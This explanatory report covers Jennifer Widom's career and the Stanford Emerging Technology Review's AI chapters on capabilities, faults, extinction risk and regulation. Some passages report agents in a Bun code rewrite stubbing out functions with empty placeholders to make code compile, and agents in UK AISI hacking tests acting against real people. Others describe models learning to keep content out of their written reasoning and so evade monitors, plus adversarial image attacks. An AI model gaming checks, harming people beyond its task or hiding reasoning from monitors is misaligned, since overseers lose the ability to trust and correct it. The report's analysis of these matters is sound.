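# Jennifer Widom and the Stanford Emerging Technology Review on Artificial Intelligence

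## Jennifer Widom and how the Review is made

Jennifer Widom is a computer scientist at Stanford University, the dean of its School of Engineering, and a co-chair of the Stanford Emerging Technology Review. The Review is a programme that explains new technologies to American policymakers and business leaders. Its main product is a book-length survey of ten fields, with three editions published in November 2023, February 2025 and January 2026. Each edition opens with a foreword signed by the co-chairs, and its first chapter is about artificial intelligence. Stanford researchers also brief officials and teach courses for congressional staff. Because Widom's name appears at the front of the Review, anyone looking for her opinion of AI is likely to start there, so it matters who wrote which part.

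### A career in databases

Widom's first degree was in music, from Indiana University in 1982. She earned a doctorate in computer science at Cornell in 1987, worked at IBM's Almaden Research Center in San Jose, and joined the Stanford faculty in 1993. Her research has always concerned data management, according to Stanford University's February 2017 announcement, *Computer scientist Jennifer Widom named dean of Stanford School of Engineering*. Data management is the study of how computer systems store, organise and search information.

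Widom's web page lists LORE and STREAM among her projects. LORE was a system for semistructured data, which carries its own labels, as an XML file does, and need not fit the fixed columns of a table. STREAM dealt with data streams, such as sensor readings, where the system has to answer questions about records as they arrive. Her group also worked on uncertain data and on provenance, the history of where data came from. The group put all its prototype software in the public domain. Stanford School of Engineering's *Dean’s Office* attributes her influence on commercial database tools to that practice and to her advice to companies. In 2007 she won the Edgar F. Codd Innovations Award, a prize for database research.

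Widom knows computing as a researcher and has spent years among people who build AI systems. But her field is neither machine learning nor AI safety, so her research gives her no special authority on how large models behave or what might go wrong with them.

She is also known as a teacher. In the autumn of 2011 she created one of Stanford's first three massive open online courses, an introduction to databases. A self-study version was still attracting thousands of students in 2017, and the course now runs as five separate ones. She spent part of a sabbatical in 2016–17 teaching short courses on big data and running design workshops in 15 countries, including Peru, Tanzania and Bangladesh.

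Widom also chaired the computer science department from 2009 to 2014 and served as senior associate dean of engineering from 2014 to 2016. She became dean of the engineering school on 13 March 2017, when it had about 5,300 students and more than 240 faculty members. One of her stated aims was to tie engineering more closely to the rest of the university, so that professors in every field would feel lucky to have a top engineering school next door. The Review, a joint project with a policy institute, fits that aim.

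Widom was still dean on 28 September 2026, when Alderson (2026) reported in *Academic, not partisan* on a manufacturing course that Stanford was developing with the US Department of State. Stanford's president, Jonathan Levin, brought the idea to Widom to see whether anyone at the university would be interested. She suggested professors Joseph DeSimone and Allison Okamura, who took it on. Okamura, a robotics specialist, had earlier served on the Review's faculty council.

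### A senator's question

The Review goes back to a visit to Stanford by Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, around the start of 2022. Amy Zegart, a senior fellow at the Hoover Institution and one of the Review's co-chairs, told the story at its Washington launch in January 2024, according to a Hoover Institution transcript. She said that Warner had asked how Stanford was thinking about emerging technology, and that the Review was the homework he had set. Zegart was introducing Warner to an audience, so some of this may be courtesy, but her account fits the purpose the founders gave publicly.

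Condoleezza Rice, the former US secretary of state who directs the Hoover Institution, announced the Review on 30 November 2022 at a symposium reception. The Stanford Daily's *Hoover Institution announces creation of The Stanford Emerging Technology Review* (2022) reports her reasoning that Silicon Valley moves fast, Washington acts differently, and somebody has to translate between them. Widom was to lead the professors from the School of Engineering.

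Hoover and the School of Engineering were the two founding partners. According to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review's introduction to a video with Rice and Widom, Stanford's researchers supplied the science and Hoover's fellows the policy analysis. Axios' *Stanford aims to help policy makers prepare for AI, robotics and more* (2023) described Hoover as a mainstream-conservative think tank and the leader of the effort. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence had joined as a third partner by the 2026 edition.

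The co-chairs changed too. The Hoover Institution named four in its release for the first edition: Rice, Widom, Zegart and the economist John Taylor, also a senior fellow at Hoover. The 2026 edition has only Rice, Widom and Zegart. Widom is the only engineer in either group, which makes her the natural person to vouch for the science, while her co-chairs have made careers of policy.

### Ten fields, and a doubt about lists

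Every edition covers ten technologies. In 2023 they were artificial intelligence, biotechnology and synthetic biology, cryptography, sustainable energy, materials science, neuroscience, nuclear technologies, robotics, semiconductors, and space.

Warner raised reservations about the format at the Washington launch. Some years earlier, as the new vice chair of the Senate intelligence committee, he had asked the CIA, the Commerce Department and two other offices for their lists of priority technologies, and each gave him a different one. He told Zegart he was grateful for Stanford's list but was still asking himself, "is the list focusing or is it limiting?" He worried that a breakthrough could come tomorrow, and that a slow-moving government might by then have committed itself to an outdated list.

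Zegart answered that the Review also looks at how technologies contribute to one another, which a list tends to hide. The foreword to Stanford University's *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026) gives a fuller answer. The co-chairs write there that the list may change from year to year because any way of sorting technologies is bound to shift. They keep the number at ten to force themselves to choose what to cover and how deeply. Quantum computing used to be part of the chapter on semiconductors, but in 2026 it moved to a new chapter on quantum technologies. Lasers had a chapter in 2025, but a year later the editors moved them into the discussion of themes that cut across fields. Nuclear technologies no longer have their own chapter. Eight of the ten chapters have stayed the same throughout.

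This only partly answers Warner's objection. The Review can change its list of technologies with each edition, but an agency that had built a budget around the 2023 list could not revise that budget nearly as easily. The co-chairs added the quantum chapter "because of so much current interest in and concern about" the field. At the launch, Zegart had hoped that the Review would give officials earlier warning than they could get from reading papers or going to conferences. Choosing topics by current interest will keep the list up to date, but it will not often provide that early warning.

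The Stanford Emerging Technology Review had no 2024 edition because its team delayed production until a new administration had taken office at the start of 2025, according to the Review's website. The second edition therefore came out about fifteen months after the first. The third covers developments up to December 2025.

### From seminar to briefing

The Hoover Institution's original plan put the work under a council of Stanford faculty, with one member responsible for each of the ten fields. That member would lead regular discussions with experts, gather comments on the accuracy of the text before publication, and help with briefings afterwards. Rice, Widom, Taylor and Zegart were to chair the council.

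The 2026 foreword describes how the process came to work in practice. A tenured professor leads the review of each field and gives a seminar on it to the other faculty contributors, invited discussants, and members of an advisory board. Only some of the listeners know the field, so the seminar is a sensible test for a text that outsiders have to understand. More than a dozen postdoctoral scholars and undergraduate research assistants interview professors across the university and draft background material. Herbert Lin, a Hoover fellow in cyber policy and security, oversees the project as director and editor in chief, and Martin Giles is managing editor. The faculty adviser for AI is the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li.

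Many people therefore read each chapter, and the programme as a whole now involves more than one hundred scholars from forty departments and institutes. But this process differs from a scientific journal's review. The co-chairs mention no anonymous referees, and most of the discussion they describe takes place among people at one university. They also don't describe themselves as drafting any of the chapters.

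Each chapter starts with an overview of the basic ideas and terms, followed by key developments, an "over the horizon" look at where the technology may be heading, and the policy issues that lawmakers are likely to face in the next few years. A closing chapter covers the effects of all ten fields on economic growth, national security, sustainability, health and civil society.

About half of the work comes after the book is printed. In the year before the third edition, contributors briefed people in Congress, the White House, the Commerce and Defense departments and the intelligence agencies. They ran multi-day "boot camps" for congressional staff on AI, on biotechnology and on emerging technologies in general, and held round tables for chief executives, journalists and officials from allied countries. The third edition launched in Washington on 28 January 2026, and the Hoover Institution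 listed Widom, Lin and Li among the speakers.

The co-chairs' explanation of why a university should produce the Review depends partly on two terms used throughout the AI chapters. A large language model is an AI system that developers train on very large amounts of text so that it can predict and thereby generate text; ChatGPT is a well-known example. Compute is the processing power needed to train and run AI models, and most of it comes from specialised chips. To show how much more compute industry has than universities, the co-chairs compare two announcements from 2024. Princeton planned to buy 300 advanced NVIDIA chips for about $9 million. Meta planned to have 350,000 of the same chips, more than a thousand times as many, by the end of the year, at an estimated cost of $10 billion. Researchers have moved to where the chips are, and in 2022 more than 70 percent of new AI PhDs from US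 universities took jobs in industry.

The co-chairs conclude that independent study of AI's weaknesses and risks will become both more important and more difficult. The contributors to their own AI chapter face this difficulty. They are free of any one company's interests, but they work at a university, and the co-chairs say no university has close to what it needs to build the most sophisticated language models.

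### Three rules, and what they mean for quoting Widom

Near the end of the 2026 foreword, the co-chairs give policymakers three rules for reading the book. The same rules also settle most questions about which of its sentences readers can fairly attribute to Widom.

The Review offers no specific policy recommendations. The co-chairs say that Washington is full of reports whose recommendations nobody remembers, and that opinions are easier to find than expert knowledge. They describe the book's mission as "informing, not advocating", although the same foreword includes a lengthy argument that federal spending on basic research has fallen too far. Individual professors may have views on what the government should do, and some write and advise on policy elsewhere. An argument for or against regulating AI in an AI chapter is therefore no evidence that Widom agrees with it. Nor can anyone infer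 that she opposes a law because a chapter doesn't recommend it, since the chapters leave out such recommendations by design.

The co-chairs also describe the book as "*a* view from Stanford, not *the* view from Stanford". They write that faculty who took part may disagree with some of it, and that colleagues who did not take part would probably have described the same fields differently. Contributors to the AI chapter need not accept every line of it, so a co-chair from another branch of computer science certainly need not. "Widom warns that language models make things up" would therefore be a poor way to report a sentence from that chapter. "The Review's AI chapter, which Widom co-chairs" would be wrong because she co-chairs the programme, not the chapter. An accurate attribution names the chapter and its edition, and mentions Widom only if she has made the point somewhere herself.

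The last rule is to remember the audience. The book is an introduction to research for nontechnical readers, and the Review's other products go deeper into particular fields. The co-chairs had this audience in mind from the start, calling in Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Foreword* (2023) for "a new model of technology education for nontechnical leaders". A primer has to omit and simplify, so a simple explanation of how a language model works shows what the editors thought a congressional aide needed to know, not the limit of what Widom or Li understands. Similarly, a risk may get only one paragraph because of a judgement about the danger, or only because the book has nine other technologies to cover.

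Widom signs the forewords, so it is fair to report that she holds the views in them. In the 2026 foreword, the co-chairs write that the role of universities as the engine of innovation is at risk and that "there is no plan B". Rice and Zegart also signed it, and the signatures do not show who chose the words or who compromised. Widom speaks for herself alone only in her own interviews, speeches and statements.

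## What the Review says AI can do and how it fails

The Review's three AI chapters express high hopes for the technology but also list many of its faults. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Artificial Intelligence*, from the 2023 edition, calls AI a foundational technology that, like electricity and the internet, could transform how society operates. The wording is stronger in Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), where AI is "supercharging" other scientific fields and could transform societies, economies and politics worldwide. In every edition, the next key takeaway is that even the most advanced AI fails in ways that are hard to predict and hard to fix.

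The comparison with electricity means that the contributors expect many other fields to build on AI. Most of their examples are narrower tools than a chatbot. One system that detects strokes qualified in 2020 for payment by Medicare, the US public health insurer for older people. Another screened seven thousand compounds and found one that stops a drug-resistant bacterium from growing. Some farmers have cut their herbicide use by as much as 90 percent with tools that spray only the weeds. In the 2023 edition, the contributors imagined AI taking over the long, dull part of a trucker's route. In the 2025 edition, they reported that a consortium's driverless trucks had carried tyres for more than 50,000 miles.

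### Likely words and exam scores

All three chapters use the same example to show how a large language model predicts the next words from the statistics of its training text. "Thank you" is far more common than "thank zebras", so a model is unlikely to put zebras in a thank-you note. The 2025 and 2026 chapters add that these models do not think or feel as people do, even when their answers make it seem so.

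This is a fair description of how a model produces text, but it leaves out what a model has to compute to predict well, which is the harder question when the next words are a legal argument or a working program. The contributors may have grown more cautious about this. In 2023 and 2025 they explained invented answers by writing that a model "does not have an understanding of the real world". The 2026 chapter describes the same fault without that sentence, but its whole list of faults is shorter, so they may have cut it only to save space.

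The Review first includes exam results in 2025. Language models had by then beaten the median human score on a clinical examination in obstetrics and gynaecology, tests of divergent thinking (the ability to come up with many different ideas), and the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. The contributors warn that a model that does well on an exam may not have mastered the skill the exam is meant to test. Examiners assume that a person who answers the questions can also do the work, but nobody has shown that the same is true of a model. In 2026 the contributors add that finding valid ways to measure models remains an open research problem, citing a paper co-written by Anka Reuel, a doctoral student who contributed to that year's chapter.

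### The sums for GPT-4

The Stanford Emerging Technology Review uses GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, to illustrate scale. Its figures allow three short calculations. The last assumes 100 to 300 million queries a day, because the Review says only "hundreds of millions."

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the training chips | 25,000 chips × $10,000 | $250 million |
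| Training energy in household terms | 50 million kWh ÷ 11,000 kWh per US household per year | about 4,500 households for a year |
| Energy for answering queries | 2 Wh × 100–300 million queries | 200,000–600,000 kWh a day |

The contributors estimate that other hardware brings the first figure to at least a few hundred million dollars. This is the purchase price, and OpenAI could reuse the chips for other models, so GPT-4's share of the cost would be lower. Salaries and electricity would add to it.

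The training run took about 100 days, or 60 million chip-hours, so 50 million kWh is roughly 0.8 kW per chip. That is plausible if it includes each chip's share of the power for servers and cooling. The two estimates are consistent, but they don't confirm each other, because the contributors' notes cite articles by Kasper Groes Albin Ludvigsen for both.

The contributors estimate that queries cost several tens of thousands of dollars a day, which is consistent with an electricity price of about 10 cents per kWh. At these rates, answering questions would use as much energy as the whole training run within three to eight months. For comparison, they say a Google search uses 0.3 Wh and an AAA battery holds 2 Wh. In 2026 they note that reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, have made queries substantially more expensive. But they still use a figure of 2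 Wh per query from a July 2023 article, so the daily total is a poor guide to ChatGPT's energy use at the end of 2025.

The Review's estimate of GPT-4's training text rose from around a million books in 2023 to around 100 million books, or 10 trillion words, in 2025. GPT-4 was the same model in both years, so the hundredfold rise is a correction, though a reader who compares the editions could easily mistake it for growth in the training data. None of the three chapters cites a source for its figure or mentions the change.

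The 2026 edition still uses GPT-4 to illustrate the scale of training, although it names Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro among current well-known models. Its cost figures for GPT-4 give a newcomer a roughly correct sense that training such a model takes an industrial-scale budget, but a policymaker shouldn't use them to estimate what a leading model costs now.

### The faults and the evidence for them

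Some faults come directly from the training data. A facial recognition system trained mainly on pictures of one ethnic group may be less accurate for everyone else, and its users may then disproportionately single out members of other groups. Models can also reproduce personal information from their training text, which developers gather from the internet without much filtering. The 2026 contributors expect this privacy concern to grow as people turn to AI for help with their mental health.

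The Review says that AI systems generally lack explainability, the ability to give the reasoning behind a conclusion and the data it rests on. This matters little in many uses, but the Review argues that in medicine, doctors and patients need a reason to trust what a system tells them.

In the Review's first edition, in 2023, the contributors' example of an altered image was a photograph of a panda. An AI system labelled it correctly with 57.7 percent confidence, but after researchers added a little visual noise, the system labelled it a gibbon with 99.3 percent confidence. In 2025 the contributors replaced the panda with a stop sign, which a system mistakes for a yield sign after someone alters a few pixels, a change invisible to the naked eye. The stop sign makes the danger more obvious to a policymaker, but the panda is more informative because the system was surer of its wrong answer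 than of its right one. A user who watched the confidence score would have had no warning. The 2025 chapter also describes transferability, in which attackers develop an alteration on one model and then use it against another. In one study this worked as often as 80 percent of the time, so keeping a model secret gives only partial protection.

New evidence made the contributors less worried about deepfakes, which are realistic but fake audio and video. In 2025 they described a recording that appeared just before Slovakia's September 2023 election, in which a candidate seemed to discuss buying votes, and automated calls in New Hampshire that imitated President Biden's voice and told people not to vote in the state's primary. A year later they wrote that such fakes had disrupted the 2024 US elections less than many people had feared, and that crude edits of ordinary video had been more common.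 They still worry about future elections.

In all three editions, the contributors cite as evidence of overtrust a finding that people with an AI coding assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure. In 2026 they call this "a recent study", but Perry, Srivastava and colleagues first posted it, as *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. Their assistant ran on Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code.

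Perry and colleagues randomly assigned volunteers to work with or without the assistant, and let everyone search the web. The assistant group had 33 people, and the comparison group was small, with only 14. The analysis covers five tasks, such as encrypting text, adding an entry to a database, and opening files only from a permitted folder. On four of the five, people with the assistant wrote insecure solutions more often. About 85 percent of the participants were students, although the 2025 and 2026 contributors call them developers.

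The experiment cannot show how secure the code from a 2026 model is. The overconfidence is more likely to have lasted because it concerns people more than software, but confirming that would also require a new test. The chapters omit the practical finding that participants who specified the task carefully and supplied function declarations got more secure code. One of the researchers, Dan Boneh, also wrote the Review's 2025 chapter on cryptography, so the contributors were citing a colleague.

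The Review illustrates hallucination, its word for plausible but false output, with an anecdote. In September 2024 a Stanford professor asked an AI model to list ten of her publications. Five were real, and the model had invented the other five, with titles and summaries. When she told it that the last two were hallucinations, it replaced them with two more invented publications. One conversation with an unnamed model doesn't show how often this happens, but it does show why the fault is hard to catch, since the professor knew her own publications and most users would have had to look them up.

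In every edition, the contributors end the list by saying that researchers are working on these problems but that their fixes tend not to carry over to other cases. They wrote that this was true "in most cases" in 2023 and 2025, and "often" in 2026. This is perhaps the chapter's most useful warning for anyone who buys or regulates AI, because it means that a company can fix a failure reported in the newspapers and leave similar ones in place. The contributors cite no evidence for the claim in any edition.

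### Agents, as they looked in 2025

AI agents are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human input. The Review first gave them their own section in 2026, under the heading "Over the Horizon". It says that businesses already use agents for customer service and invoice processing, but that present-day agents "face major limitations".

The first limitation is memory, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Engineers call this limit the context length and measure it in tokens, which are words or parts of words. It had grown dramatically, but the contributors judged it still too small for many long tasks, especially those that continued across sessions.

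The Review then describes three ways an agent with enough memory can still fail. In goal drift, the agent turns from its original objective to less relevant ones. In an infinite loop, it repeats the same steps without progress. In resource exhaustion, it uses so much computing power or memory that its performance suffers or the system fails.

The last limitation is poor interoperability. Most agents could not exchange information smoothly with other agents or outside systems. The contributors saw progress in the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for such connections that Anthropic had introduced in November 2024 and that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft had adopted.

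The chapter gives its time of writing as September 2025, three months before the edition's cut-off. Some readers took the section as a judgment about the year ahead. The AI Breakdown's podcast episode of 22 March 2026, *Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026*, was subtitled "AI Agents Aren't Ready for Work Yet".

### The same judgements in late 2026

Six weeks after that episode, the programmer Jarred Sumner set a team of agents to work on Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the agents translated 535,496 lines of code from one programming language, Zig, into another, Rust, in 11 days. Up to about 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude worked at once. For each task, one copy wrote the code, two others looked for mistakes, and another made the corrections. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public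 prices, and Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed a year to do the same work.

Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so he had reasons to describe the work favorably. But the software is real and in use. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, found the names of 563 Rust source files in his copy of Claude Code, the Anthropic product that runs on Bun.

The Review's judgement about memory is now the most out of date. Sumner spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, which wrote them into a guide. Other agents compiled a second file on how the program managed its memory, and every later agent could consult both. The first full draft produced some 16,000 errors, which the system saved to a file and divided among the agents. Each copy of Claude still had a limited context, but by sharing these files the agents could work on a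 program too large for any one copy to hold.

Other faults appeared much as the contributors had described them. About two minutes into the first full run, agents began undoing one another's work. Sumner stopped this by banning the commands responsible and splitting the agents between four separate copies of the code. The machine ran out of disk space and crashed several times, partly because Bun's tests are demanding. When Sumner asked for code that would compile, agents replaced the troublesome functions with empty placeholders. This looks like goal drift, but a misread instruction would explain it equally well. Sumner fixed it by changing the instructions and having the reviewing agents reject long excuses for workarounds.

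The list of weaknesses was still accurate in 2026, but the weaknesses no longer kept agents from doing very large jobs. This job suited them unusually well because they had a working program to copy, more than a million automatic checks for errors, and an experienced engineer watching over them for most of the 11 days. Few office tasks come with so much help. The result also supports the warning about exam scores. The new version passed every test in Bun's collection, more than 60,000 of them on one system, but it still contained 19 new faults that Sumner's team later found and fixed.

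Goal drift has turned out to be more serious than the contributors suggested. They treated it mainly as something that makes agents less useful. Since then, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has run a test of hacking skills in which agents had internet access. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that in a few runs the agents took sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. AISI described this as one of several such incidents in the field and paused its riskiest tests while it tightened security.

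The judgement on explainability has also held, for a reason the 2026 contributors did not discuss. They mention reasoning models only for their cost, but the steps these models write down had given developers a partial view of how a system reaches its answers, and a second AI system can read those steps to catch an agent before it does harm. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported on 2 December that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

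The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports the institute's figures in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the best earlier result. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when researchers told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The Review's January 2026 statement that AI systems generally cannot explain themselves still held in December, and there was more reason to worry about it by then.

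## What the Review says about extinction risk and regulation

The Review featured the risk of an existential catastrophe (human extinction or something comparably permanent) in 2023, cut the discussion back in 2025 and left it out of the AI chapter in 2026. Researchers have already observed most of the faults that the AI chapters list, but nobody has observed an existential catastrophe, so the contributors had to decide how much space to give it. Over the same period, the Review's account of regulation moved from whether governments can control AI research to which country's rules will prevail.

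### Three editions on extinction

Each AI chapter opens with three key takeaways. The first two, on AI's promise and its faults, have changed little, but the third has been different each time. In 2023, it described a "substantial debate" among AI experts about whether AI poses a long-term existential risk and whether its current weaknesses matter more.

A short section of that chapter explained the debate through artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the Stanford Emerging Technology Review defined as AI able to perform any intellectual task a human can, including learning. Some people saw the first signs of AGI in large language models. Because an AGI would run on a computer, it would probably learn much faster than people and soon surpass them, and without good governance such systems might threaten humanity. The Review then quoted a one-sentence statement from May 2023 that called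 for treating the "risk of extinction from AI" as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, hundreds of prominent people signed it, two months after an open letter had asked AI laboratories to pause giant AI experiments. The Review also presented the opposing view that "low-probability doomsday scenarios" distract from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and lost jobs.

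The 2025 chapter kept the section "Existential Concerns About AI" but dropped the extinction statement and the sentence explaining what its signatories feared. It now traced the debate to a belief "in some quarters" that AGI will arrive soon, and added that nobody had presented substantial evidence that current models have such capabilities. The chapter kept the argument about present harms and added hallucinations to its list, so a new reader would find the reply to the extinction argument but not the argument itself.

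The new sentence about evidence also concerns today's models, while the 2023 contributors had described a fear about future systems. If today's models show no sign of AGI, the danger may be further off, but a policymaker can infer little from that about how serious it would be when it came.

The 2026 AI chapter has no section on existential risk, and neither its text nor its glossary mentions AGI. The subject was not moved to the two closing chapters either. *Crosscutting Themes and Commonalities* (2026) cites Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, in a passage on surprises in science. Hinton was astonished by AI's progress and predicted that it will surpass human intelligence. The passage then turns to the "AI winters", periods when enthusiasm for the field collapsed, and does not discuss what would happen if Hinton were right. *Technology Applications by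 Policy Area* (2026) covers bias, privacy, deepfakes and jobs.

These parts of the edition come closest to discussing an AI catastrophe in two remarks about nuclear weapons. The applications chapter warns that adversaries may not share the Pentagon's ethical limits on AI, especially in nuclear command and control. In the foreword, the co-chairs of the Stanford Emerging Technology Review list "AI-enabled nuclear command and control disasters" among the risks that scientific cooperation with China could reduce. They compare this with the Cold War, when American and Soviet scientists worked together to prevent accidental war. Widom signed the foreword, so it is fair to attribute this warning to her. But the warning is about what might happen if governments use AI in their nuclear systems, and a reader can accept it without believing that AI might escape human control.

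The foreword explains why the Review added a chapter on quantum technologies and dropped the one on lasers, but not why the section on existential risk is missing. The omission is therefore not evidence that the contributors, let alone Widom, have come to think the risk is small.

### From "impossible to regulate" to "stiff opposition"

In 2023 the contributors wrote that research on foundational AI is "difficult if not impossible to regulate". Other countries have strong incentives to continue this research regardless of what the United States does, and a company that holds back voluntarily may lose to its competitors. The contributors thought specific uses of AI would be easier to regulate, because health care, finance and law already have regulatory frameworks.

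This division between research and uses left out a third option, which lawmakers have since taken up. A government can place duties on the companies that build the most powerful models without banning research or waiting for a hospital or bank to use them. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 did this by requiring developers to tell the government when they were training advanced systems that posed a serious risk to national security or public health, and to share the results of their safety tests.

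The 2025 chapter's third takeaway was that mandatory regulatory regimes, "even those to stave off catastrophic risks", would face "stiff opposition" from AI researchers and companies, while voluntary ones were more likely to win support. The main American case was California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have let courts hold the creators of advanced models liable for catastrophic harms unless they had taken certain precautions. Opponents objected to its definition of an advanced model and to the burden on start-ups and universities. They also thought it unfair to blame developers for harmful products that others build with their models.

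The Review gave only the opponents' reasons, and its phrase "AI researchers" suggests more agreement in the field than there was. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, supported the bill. Fei-Fei Li, the Review's faculty adviser for AI, publicly opposed it.

As an example of the voluntary approach, the Review cites the Seoul summit of May 2024, where sixteen AI organisations agreed to publish safety frameworks and set thresholds for intolerable risks. Companies' support for such promises does not show that the promises work. The chapter also warns that firms worried about less constrained foreign rivals will find it hard to restrict their own research.

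### What happened to the forecast

An early test of the forecast came within months, in September 2025, when California Governor Gavin Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047, signed SB 53. The law requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It also protects employees who raise safety concerns. It does not include SB 1047's liability for catastrophic harm.

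Companies were divided over SB 53. Anthropic endorsed it before it passed. OpenAI and Meta preferred a single federal approach, but both commented favourably after Newsom signed the bill. Several technology trade groups opposed it. The forecast correctly predicted resistance but overestimated how united and effective it would be. Companies had objected strongly to liability, but found a duty to publish a safety plan easier to accept.

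SB 53 also wrote into law much of what companies had promised in Seoul. Those voluntary commitments probably made the law easier to pass, because the leading developers were already writing the documents it required. The 2025 takeaway, by contrast, presents voluntary and mandatory regimes as rivals.

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, places requirements on high-risk systems and on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that include language models. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review's 2026 AI chapter describes the accompanying code of practice, which thirteen independent experts wrote with input from nearly a thousand participants. The code covers transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but companies that follow the code have a recognised way to meet some of their legal duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in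 2025, while Meta refused.

The 2026 contributors dropped both the claim about foundational research and the prediction of stiff opposition, and described a patchwork of rules instead. President Trump had revoked Biden's order. Colorado had passed duties to prevent discrimination by high-risk AI systems, and Texas had banned AI designed to manipulate behaviour. The contributors mentioned more than fifteen California bills but named only AB 2013, which makes developers disclose their training data. Their table left out SB 53, the better test of what they had written a year earlier. They reported that supporters saw the states as policy laboratories, while critics feared that companies would face conflicting rules across the country.

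The Review also describes a change of tone among governments. The 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain was about safety, but the 2025 summit in France put more emphasis on innovation and industrial adoption. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, and its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Existential risk disappeared from the AI chapter during the same period, but the edition does not connect the two changes.

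### Who writes the standards

The third takeaway of 2026 is that nations are competing to shape the global rules and standards for AI. Standards are agreed technical requirements that let products from different makers work together, as USB does for computer accessories. They can also build trust in a new product by setting a minimum level of quality and safety. Herbert Lin, the Review's director, wrote the chapter on crosscutting themes, according to the Review's *How Emerging Technologies Take Shape*. The 2026 chapter cites estimates from several countries that standards contribute between 0.2 and 0.9 percent to annual economic growth.

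But an early standard can outlive its usefulness. The chapter's example is the QWERTY keyboard, which people still use because switching would cost too much, even though other layouts are faster and easier to learn. The same could happen with AI safety tests. The contributors say that nobody has settled how to measure what a model can do, so if a government fixed a test in law today, companies might still be passing it long after it had stopped being informative.

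The Review treats standards mainly as a source of geopolitical influence. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, went further in a post quoted by Pekingnology, writing that the real threat to AI safety would be to let any other nation set the global standard. It matters who writes the rules, especially for surveillance or censorship, but a model that engineers cannot reliably control is no safer if it meets an American standard rather than a Chinese one.

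### Too fast, too slow

Lin describes a "Goldilocks challenge" that applies to all ten technologies. Innovation that moves too fast can upset the interests of people it affects and provoke a backlash, but a country that innovates too slowly can lose the advantages of being first. As examples of backlash, he lists calls for AI regulation alongside the reactions to genetically modified food in Europe and the Concorde airliner. To illustrate the risk of moving too slowly, he cites reports that the United States is falling behind China in AI.

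This is a sensible way to think about most technologies, because governments can usually correct either mistake. Airlines retired Concorde, and Europeans can still change their minds about genetically modified crops. But while a country may regain a lost lead in AI, nobody could recover from extinction. Even a small chance of extinction would therefore be a reason to accept more delay than the Goldilocks picture suggests. How much more depends on the size of that chance, which the 2026 edition doesn't discuss in its treatment of this theme.

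The theme's wording has changed too. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Crosscutting Themes and Commonalities* (2025) warned that a push to deploy new capabilities "may give short shrift to" safety, security and ethics, which puts some responsibility on the people pushing for deployment. The 2026 version still lists safety among the things rapid change could harm, but the consequence it identifies is public backlash against the technology.

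### DeepSeek and the limits of export controls

The Review uses the term "frontier bias" for the mistaken assumption that only the newest technology can be transformational. Lin illustrates it with old or simple technologies that changed the world. Off-the-shelf drones have had a large effect on the war in Ukraine, and some 75 million AK-47 rifles are in use because the gun is cheap and easy to make. He notes that the Review's own audience has this bias, since most requests for briefings are about whatever is newest.

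In the 2026 foreword, the co-chairs use DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, as their example. Its language model showed that there are "many pathways to success", not all of which need the most advanced computing resources American firms have. DeepSeek fits the definition less well than the AK-47 because its model was new and competed with the best models. It is better evidence against the narrower belief that only companies with the most compute can build a strong model.

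That belief matters for safety law as well as for competition with China. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. If developers learn to get dangerous capabilities from less compute, a threshold like this will exclude some of the models it was meant to cover. The objection to SB 1047's definition of an advanced model therefore had some force, though it supports writing a better definition as much as it supports having no law.

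The same belief underlies U.S. export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips to China in order to slow its progress. The AI contributors write that freely available models and more efficient training may make the controls less effective. They describe a choice between holding rivals back, speeding up progress at home, and trying both. They add that reports in August 2025 suggested President Trump might let Nvidia and AMD sell certain chips to China in return for 15 percent of the revenue. The executive summary published by Stanford University says that semiconductor controls constrain China in the short term but will probably push it to build an industry less exposed to Western pressure.

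Lin thinks that controls gain time, and that policymakers too often treat gaining time as the goal. He suggests using that time, for example, to reform immigration to attract talented researchers. He does not mention that people worried about extinction would want to use it to work out how to control more capable systems before anyone builds them.

### How much space extinction deserves

There is a reasonable case for giving present harms most of the space. A biased facial recognition system harms identifiable people. Investigators can measure how often it fails and hold someone responsible, and existing agencies can act on their findings now. Nobody can test a system that does not exist in the same way, and legislators who read mainly about extinction may neglect problems they could address today. Lin's warning about hype, that promises often go well beyond the evidence, applies to frightening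 predictions as much as to hopeful ones.

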